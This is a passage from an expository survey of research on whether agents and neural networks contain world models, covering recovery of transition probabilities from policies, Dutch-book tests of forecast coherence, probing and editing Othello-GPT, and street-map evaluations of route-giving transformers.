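Each attempt has two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so 100 attempts make a goal of depth $n = 201$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 0.048 of the true value of 0.3. With $\delta = 0.9$, the error can be as large as 0.145, and the observer would need nine times as many attempts to reduce that limit to 0.048. An agent that often fails at very deep goals must therefore still have learned the probabilities accurately, as long as it does not exceed its failure rate.

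Estimates of rare outcomes are much less certain. If the robot falls off the ramp once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 attempts without a fall. Even a perfect robot would then choose "at most 0 falls", and the observer would estimate the probability of a fall as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with a limited goal depth or some regret may never need to learn about such transitions. If a fall permanently disables the robot, the theorem does not apply, because the robot cannot return to the foot of the ramp.

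### Short-sighted agents, randomness and hidden states

Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action need not have learned the transition probabilities, and that an observer cannot infer useful bounds on them from its policy. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal. If driving forward reaches the charger with probability 0.6 and turning left with 0.5, it drives forward, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. The longer goals in the recovery procedure reveal more because they require the agent to compare how often something will happen with a threshold that the observer controls.

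*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices. The failure rate must now be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the threshold at which the more probable first action changes. The guarantee is somewhat weaker: in the ramp example with 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, the error can be up to 0.074 instead of 0.048.

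Cifuentes proves the same guarantee for agents that see only part of the state, and it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals refer to the real, hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it has made the required attempts, since there is no penalty for delay. It needs to know $p$ to choose the right alternative, but not which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes may not need to know the underlying world.

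A further result requires less of the agent. The original goals combine an enormous number of sequences, because 50 successes in 100 attempts can occur in about $10^{29}$ different orders. Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences, such as "reach the top at the first attempt, or fail three times in a row". When $p = 0.3$, three failures in a row are more likely, at 0.343, so a perfect agent picks them. Four failures in a row have a probability of only 0.240, so if the goal requires four, the agent picks success at the first attempt. Those two choices alone show that $p$ lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

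### Recoverable from choices or represented inside

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in a weak sense. They prove that one can recover the transition probabilities from an agent's choices, but they say this does not establish that the agent uses a model to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would pass their test. Li and colleagues considered a similar table-driven program for tic-tac-toe and declined to credit it with a model of the game.

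A neural network's policy depends on its activations, so Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable network must encode the model in them. However, the procedure works out each probability by combining answers to many different goals, and each answer shows only roughly whether $p$ is above or below a threshold. The proof does not require any single activation to hold a number that a probe could read.

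The procedure can also miss what an agent has learned. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, its choices will be poor, and an observer will recover a poor model from them. To learn the agent's own beliefs, an observer can instead assume that the agent chooses almost optimally *according to its own model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

Real agents probably don't satisfy the limit on failures. In a realistic environment, nobody can calculate the best possible chance of success for every goal. An agent's competence also often varies between tasks. GPT-5, for example, crossed the frozen lake far more reliably than it solved Sokoban puzzles. Newer agents may be more consistent.

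Experiments also tested agents that break the limit. The agents were trained on increasingly long records of random movement in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work in simple environments. But a low average error can hide a large error in the one transition that matters, as with the delivery robot and the staircase.

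The recovered model may also be too inaccurate for planning over long periods. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent's choices determine each probability to within about 0.01. If every action has two possible outcomes and every estimate is wrong by this much, Lobel and Parr's bound, the tighter version of the simulation lemma, allows an error in a policy's value of about half the largest possible value when $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a worst case, and deeper goals reduce the error, but competence at one set of goals still does not guarantee a model accurate enough for all others.

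Competence at many goals also doesn't require all the causal knowledge in the first theorem. Two features of a state may change together, and it's usually impossible to tell from the transition probabilities which one influences the other. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in the original environment and still make mistakes after somebody interferes with one of those features.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

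Applying the theorems requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do. A more limited check, which needs no ground truth, is whether a system's forecasts agree with one another, as they must if they all come from one coherent model.

Suppose a system gives a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of no rain. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays £1 when the event happens, a gambler can sell the system both tickets for £1.10 and pay out exactly £1, whatever the weather. If the two forecasts added up to only 90 per cent, the gambler would buy both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists if and only if no single probability distribution could have produced all the forecasts.

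Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $b_i$ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. The measure is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i),$$

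the best guaranteed profit when the stakes add up to at most 1. In the rain example, the gambler stakes 0.5 against each event and makes 0.05. This is also the smallest change to each forecast that would make the pair coherent, to 55 and 45 per cent.

Fifteen language models forecast share returns for 100 "stock-days", each a particular stock on a particular date in the second half of 2025. For each stock-day, a model saw the previous 60 daily returns and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. There were 14 such questions, each in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its other answers. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 40 and 38.33 per cent for two neighbouring ranges but 81.67 per cent for the two combined.

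GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. Its forecasts allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 per cent of the stake, which is small but about 40 times what rounding could explain. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 19.9 per cent. Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared forecast error, or *Brier score*, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

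Most of the further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days. Some irrelevant remarks increased incoherence about tenfold, and even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent had a significant effect. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, incoherence almost disappeared. But GPT-OSS-120B may then have been able to adjust its answers to fit one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they came from one internal model.

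Forecasts can be coherent without being accurate. As Andrews and Sarkar observe, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. A Dutch book proves that at least one forecast in a set is wrong, but forecasts that avoid one could still all be wrong.

### Probabilities that depend on something unknown

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests a more specific requirement, the *law of total probability*. If $z$ stands for the possible values of something unknown, then

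$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

One question is whether a factory will close. The evidence includes a newspaper report, and the model has to judge from the newspaper's past record whether it is careful or careless. In the correct answers, the newspaper has a 25.8 per cent chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4 per cent if it is careful and 37.4 per cent if it is not. The overall chance of closure is therefore $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374$, or 30.7 per cent. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared a model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers.

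Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts. The study measures the gap between the two answers in *log-odds*, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, and both models averaged less than 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, and the two most coherent models reasoned the least.

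Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from consistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. Most of GLM's gap came from changes in wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Gemini's contradictions persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them.

Incoherence predicted error within every model, with larger gaps accompanying larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Answers with a gap above 0.5 had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less, although the two most coherent models had only six such large gaps in total. Part of this relationship is automatic, because if two answers to the same question differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The gap doesn't show which one, and the direct answer was usually the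 worse of the two for Gemini but not for Haiku.

A small gap did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 on average, about four times its average gap. Some of this error arose because many questions described probabilities only in words such as "usually", which the model had to convert to numbers.

A few questions tested causal knowledge. One gave records of batteries from two production lines and asked what share would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. Technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from the older line, which did better with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35 per cent, the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. Its separate answers about each line were all correct and implied the right figure, 60.5 per cent. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. An observer could have recovered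 the correct causal probabilities from both models' separate answers, even though their direct answers were wrong.

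## Reading and editing the world state inside a network

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether its activations hold a model of the world, because its answers can show what it has learned without showing this. The search is easier when they know exactly what that model should contain. Many have therefore studied networks trained on the board game Othello, because a short program can work out the true position from the list of moves.

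Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several squares, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

### Finding a board in a list of moves

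Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the other version and 93 per cent for an untrained network.

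To check whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent, which memorised sequences can't explain.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent misclassified by a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer, which can represent more complicated relationships, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe misclassified 25 per cent of squares on an untrained network, so most of its success depended on what Othello-GPT had learned.

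To find out whether the network used this information, they edited it. They chose one disc and changed the activations in small steps until the probe's output switched to the opposite colour. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and partly restore the old colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out.

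The edit reduced the average number of such errors in the predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The predictions therefore depended on the activations that the probe had read, even for positions unlike any in training.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes' failure depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

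A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "theirs", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc is black exactly when

$$m \times t = +1.$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe can read either of them, but it cannot in general compute their product because it only takes a weighted sum. The network contained the colour information all along, but reading it required a more complicated probe.

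The new description also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs", multiplied by a constant, to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the step-by-step method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) have since extended the probing to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report accuracies of up to 99 per cent.

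However, Othello-GPT doesn't always work out the whole board before it predicts a move. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about halfway through a game, the predictions were often legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a simpler rule that needs only part of the board. Yet editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, leaving 0.11 errors rather than 1.99. The researchers therefore suspect that the network uses both the board and some shortcuts.

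### Right answers from many partial rules

These experiments don't show how the network works out the board position. A person would update the position after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do the same. A game can have 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

The network seems to combine many partial rules. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 found one that responds when the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. The neuron shifts the network's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, because a disc placed at the edge often captures the row beside it. But it can be wrong, for example if the move captured a diagonal instead, and then later layers have to correct the board. The rule applies only to those squares, so the network needs other neurons for the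 same pattern elsewhere. The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a "bag of heuristics" like this one, but they could not rule out that it also has a more compact procedure. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, looks for more systematic rules, each specifying a direction, a square and the number of discs to flip on the way to it.

A bag of heuristics is compatible with the editing results, since a network can use heuristics to fill in a board and then use the board to choose moves. The finding matters more for predicting where the network will fail, because a collection of partial rules may fail on an unusual board where a correct general procedure for flipping discs would still work.

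Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar mechanism in four general-purpose language models doing arithmetic. They used activation patching to locate the parts that mattered, and found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle and later layer were enough for correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. In their main example, $226-68=158$, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

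No such rule can find the answer by itself, but several can. Suppose that four rules each add one point to the numbers they favour:

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

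The correct answer wins by one point, although every rule also favours wrong answers. If the rule about even numbers failed, 158 would still win, because every number that ends in 8 is even. If the rule for 140 to 165 failed, 158 would tie with 168.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by disabling all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy started at 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Other rules presumably made up for much of the loss. When the researchers disabled neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, accuracy fell much further.

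They also compared problems that Llama 3 8B got right with problems it got wrong. No fewer rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on average, either because some neurons didn't respond when they should have or because neurons gave the correct answer too little weight.

Whether such rules are good enough therefore depends on the range of cases they must handle. Othello has a fixed board and a limited number of patterns that make a move legal, so enough partial rules can cover nearly all of them, as the error rate of 0.01 per cent suggests. Arithmetic has no largest number, and a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results in the millions, whereas the column method that children learn works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers that each model reads as a single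 symbol, up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, and note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead describe the same calculations as a single algorithm. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle of ten, adding 8 to 7 means moving eight steps on from 7, which leads to 5, the last digit of 15. Replacing a number's activations with this simplified version preserved most of their effect on the answer. For three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the description did worse than a standard statistical summary of the activations, so it probably leaves something out.

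The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to a number's position on the circle of two steps. But they suggest different places where a model will fail, and neither describes a perfect calculator. GPT-J, which Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, gets only 80.5 per cent of additions of numbers below 100 right.

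### Three ways to edit a network

An edit may fail because the network doesn't contain the state, or because the editing method can't reach it. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, investigated this by training the same kind of eight-layer transformer on different environments and editing each network in three ways:

- *Pseudoinverse injection* makes the smallest change to the activations that gives a linear probe the desired reading. If the probe computes $Wz+b$ from activations $z$, and $s^*$ is the desired state, the new activations are $z + W^{+}(s^* - Wz - b)$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The researchers also tried larger and smaller changes.
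- *Gradient steering* follows the original Othello experiment. It changes the activations in 100 small steps to bring the reading of a more complicated probe closer to the desired state, and repeats this at later layers.
- An *inverse map* is a small network that runs in the opposite direction from a probe. It learns to predict the activations from the state, and the researchers overwrite the activations at one layer with its prediction for the desired state.

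All three methods learn from ordinary pairs of states and activations, without examples of what an edited world should produce. To score an edit, the researchers looked only at the parts of the output that it should change. Let $d_{\text{new}}$ be the distance between the network's prediction and the correct output for the edited world, and $d_{\text{old}}$ its distance from the output for the original world. The *edit index* is

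$$\frac{d_{\text{old}}-d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}+d_{\text{new}}}.$$

The index is $+1$ if the prediction matches the edited world exactly and $-1$ if it matches the original. An edit counted as successful if the index was at least 0.4 and the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter.

For Othello, they varied two rules. In some versions, a player could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour without having to trap anything. In others, trapped discs did not change colour. They also built Rayworld, a flat world in which two discs move at constant speed. An observer at a fixed point sees a single row of up to 128 brightness values, one per ray, and the network has to predict the next row. The network is never given a disc's distance and can infer it only from how many rays the disc covers and whether one disc hides the other. An edit in Rayworld moves one disc.

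The table gives the results for selected environments. A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a guess that ignores the network. Every edit index above 0.4 also met the condition on the whole output.

| Environment | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
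| Othello, simpler placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, discs sometimes vanish | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

### Simpler rules, fewer successful edits

Probes could read the state in every environment, but readability did not predict whether an edit would work. In Othello, the network with the most readable board was the hardest to edit. With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same chequerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe could read this board perfectly even from an untrained network, because the board can be worked out from the list of moves.

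Li and colleagues would not count this board as learned under the definition in their later paper on world models. They give a similar example from language, where counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of relationships such as the one between a country and its capital.

Simpler placement without flips is more puzzling, because the legal moves still depend on the colours. None of the three methods worked when the researchers fitted them to positions from whole games. When they fitted the inverse map only to activations after move 20, where they made the edits, its index rose from −0.03 to +0.86. The same map worked for edits a few moves earlier or later, but only when the same player was about to move. The network could therefore respond correctly to a changed board, even though edits using a single map fitted to whole games had failed.

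These results suggest that the standard rules make it more useful for the network to represent the board in the same form throughout the game. Brodjian and colleagues compared layers to find where it builds this representation. The inverse map succeeded only after the fourth and fifth layers. Preventing the last two layers from reading earlier moves hardly changed the network's predictions, but doing the same to the fifth layer and all later ones made the predictions noticeably worse. This implies that by about the fifth layer, the network has gathered nearly everything it needs from the list of moves.

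### Setting a state that steering cannot reach

In Rayworld, both probe-based methods failed to move a disc to a chosen point. Pseudoinverse injection made the probe output exactly the new position, but the predicted row of brightness values did not change accordingly. The inverse map succeeded in every version of Rayworld, though it explained only about a third of the variation in the activations it was trained to predict in the standard version.

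When the researchers overwrote the activations with the average from the ten most similar training states, the index in standard Rayworld was only +0.33, compared with +0.59 for the inverse map. This shows that the inverse map had not simply memorised similar examples. The index reached +0.91 when they ran the network on the complete history of the edited world and copied those activations across.

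To see what the inverse map was writing, Brodjian and colleagues passed the activations at each layer directly to the part of the network that produces its output. A rough version of the next row appeared after the third layer and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map began to work well at about the same point. They conclude that the map writes a partly finished version of the next observation rather than a pair of coordinates like those in the simulator.

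Steering worked better when the probes classified a disc's position by what the observer could see. The researchers grouped positions that light the same rays, and trained probes to predict a disc's group instead of its coordinates. With five rays, pseudoinverse injection reached an index of +0.51 and gradient steering +0.60. The failure had depended partly on how the researchers described the world, as with black and white in Othello.

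A successful edit also makes the network behave like a simulator only briefly. A transformer reads the whole history again at each step, and the history still shows the disc on its old path. In one test in standard Rayworld, the edit index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 one step later. The researchers could make an edit last by having the network rewrite the earlier observations to agree with it, which was possible because Rayworld's simple motion can be run backwards.

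### The least a predictor has to remember

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store and use information. A predictor can ignore any difference between two histories that will never affect what it has to predict. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two histories, $o$ the future observations, and $u$ future inputs that come from outside, such as a camera's next viewpoint. The histories belong to the same *causal state* if

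$$P(o \mid x, u) = P(o \mid x', u) \quad \text{for every possible } u.$$

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. It may contain less information than the simulator's state. In Othello with standard placement and no flips, the simulator records whether each square is empty, black or white. A predictor needs to track only which squares are full and whose turn it is, because the colours follow from the squares. Changing one disc's colour therefore tests a distinction that the network never needed, and its training data contain no evidence about what should happen.

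Adding possible future inputs can separate histories that previously shared a causal state, bringing the causal states closer to the simulator's state. Similarly, adding policies or value functions rules out some value-equivalent models.

The researchers tested this in Rayworld by changing the observer's viewpoint at every step. The network had to form its internal state before receiving the next viewpoint, then predict the next row from that state alone. With eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. When the network could look back at the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, both methods failed again, as the theory predicts. With 128 rays, however, the gain was small, and both methods still failed.

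This experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for all the results. A causal state is the minimum information an optimal predictor must remember, and a real network may keep more, or store that information in a form that is hard to edit. In addition, all the networks had the same design and depth, and the environments differed in difficulty.

The theory explains how a probe can succeed where an edit fails, since a probe can read information that the network never uses. But a failed edit is evidence against only that way of editing the state. Someone who had tried only the two steering methods in Rayworld might have concluded that the network could not respond to a disc's position, but the inverse map showed that it could. That success does not prove that the network stores positions as the simulator does. To support that claim, researchers would need to test a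 hypothesis about the computation itself, as in formal causal abstraction.

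## Testing a learned street map by its routes and by its internals

Researchers can also test a network without examining its internals, by comparing the sequences it produces with those its environment allows. For one network that gives street directions, this kind of test and a later study of its activations led to opposite conclusions about whether it had learned the map.

The simplest outside test counts how often the network's next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show why a high score can mean very little. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of possible positions with no full column is

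$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

A program that chooses a column at random, with no record of the board, picks a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules completely if, after every possible history, it allows all the legal next moves and no others. The random program shows that a network can come very close to this standard without learning anything about the board.

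### Continuations that separate two states

A better test follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. The test applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two states are different if some sequence of moves is possible from one but not from the other. This sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

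Suppose a tiny version of Connect-4 has two columns, A and B, which hold two discs each. After the history "A", there is room for one more disc in column A and two in column B. After the history "B", there is room for two in column A and one in column B. Both positions allow A and B as the next move, but the continuations BB, ABB and BAB are possible only from the first. These three sequences form the *boundary* between the two positions, because each is possible from both until its last move, which is possible only from the first. Vafa and colleagues describe a larger pair of Connect-4 positions for which the shortest separating continuation takes four moves, while about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are possible from both.

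Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two metrics. *Sequence distinction* compares histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the network allows after the first history but not after the second. If the network separates the two small boards by BB and ABB but allows BAB after both histories, its recall is two thirds. The random program's recall is zero. Precision is the share of continuations in the network's own boundary that actually separate the states.

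*Sequence compression* compares different histories that lead to the same state. "AB" and "BA" both leave one disc in each column, so the network should allow the same continuations after each. The pair fails if the network allows even one continuation after the first history but not after the second.

Networks usually give every move at least a tiny probability, so both metrics need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1 per cent. They could not check every continuation, so to measure compression they sampled 30 continuations of one history and checked whether every step also passed the cut-off after the other history.

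### Directions through Manhattan

To apply these metrics to a real map, Vafa and colleagues built a street network of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch on routes written as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. One training set contained 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another contained 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, calculated with random delays added to streets to imitate traffic. A third contained 91 million random walks.

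All three models gave good directions between pairs of intersections that were not in their training data. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The new metrics gave a very different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
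|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent on compression when Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead, and 50 per cent when they used full continuations. In a smaller trial, lowering the cut-off from 1 per cent to one in a million raised this model's compression score from 46 to 99 per cent but reduced its distinction recall from 100 to 11 per cent. No cut-off they tried gave good scores on all the metrics.

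The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. They collected 6,400 of its routes between randomly chosen intersections and used an algorithm that drew real streets wherever possible, adding a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors did not look like occasional random mistakes in routes based on a correct map.

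### What detours revealed

Vafa and colleagues simulated detours around closed roads by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The routes in its training set average about 38 turns, so roughly three trips in ten would have included a detour. This suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

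The random-walk model did far better. When half its turns were replaced with random ones, 97 per cent of its routes were still valid. That fell to 74 per cent when three quarters were replaced, and to 51 per cent when each replacement was the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on synthetic games of random legal moves scored 98 per cent on compression and at least 99 per cent on both distinction precision and distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0 per cent on compression, 65 per cent on distinction precision and 27 per cent on distinction recall. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of each network's moves, the synthetic version completed 97 per cent of games legally and the championship version completed 5 per cent.

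Good players avoid legal moves that are bad, so their games contain little evidence that such moves are legal. A network trained on these games could have learned the rules and still give a legal but bad move a probability below 1 per cent, which makes low distinction scores harder to interpret. The detour test avoids this problem because it penalises only illegal moves.

General-purpose language models showed similar inconsistencies. In seating puzzles with three people, GPT-4 always found the arrangement when the clues determined it. Vafa and colleagues then gave it pairs of clue sets that were worded differently but left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. Its answers were consistent for only 21 per cent of the states tested. Newer models may be more consistent.

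### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found what they call a "highly faithful internal map". For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave them one direction in activation space per intersection. They then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding which direction was most active. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90 per cent accurate for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

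They then edited the model's encoding of the taxi's position to test whether the model used it to choose moves. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the correct move is north. The researchers subtracted the direction for this intersection from the activations at layer 11 and added the direction for the intersection one block west of the destination. If the model uses the encoded position, it should now predict east. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct move for the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers used the directions for random intersections and never without an edit.

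Two tests gave evidence that the model also represents the streets. In the first, the researchers trained probes to predict which intersection each legal move would lead to, and the probes were right 89 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training. In the second, they added an intersection's direction to the activations and then gave the model a move. The direction that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets. Random guessing among more than 4,500 intersections would almost never be right.

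Beckmann and colleagues found that, as well as a map, the model has a "goal compass", a part of its activations that represents the direction of the destination. When they set this compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of trips that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

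### How a correct map can produce an illegal turn

The model has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers per layer, and most of the variation between intersections lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions that represent intersections therefore overlap, which is called *superposition*. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other direction averages 48 degrees. Activating one intersection partly activates others, and if the signal for the true position becomes weak enough, they can make an illegal turn more likely.

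Many such mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next turn will still be legal. The model also uses its recently recorded positions, so it can often recover its true position a move or two later.

Long trips are harder for the model. The trips Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map had a median shortest route of 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar trips, the model reached its destination on 81 per cent of them and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent. The position signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These situations made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but accounted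 for 57 per cent of the illegal moves.

To test this explanation, the researchers tried to repair the failures. In some, the true position was still the most active, but interference from other intersections had made an illegal turn likely. Clearing the interference removed 90 per cent of the probability that the model gave to illegal moves. They also ran all three of Vafa and colleagues' tests again, adding the direction for the true intersection after every move:

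| Test | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
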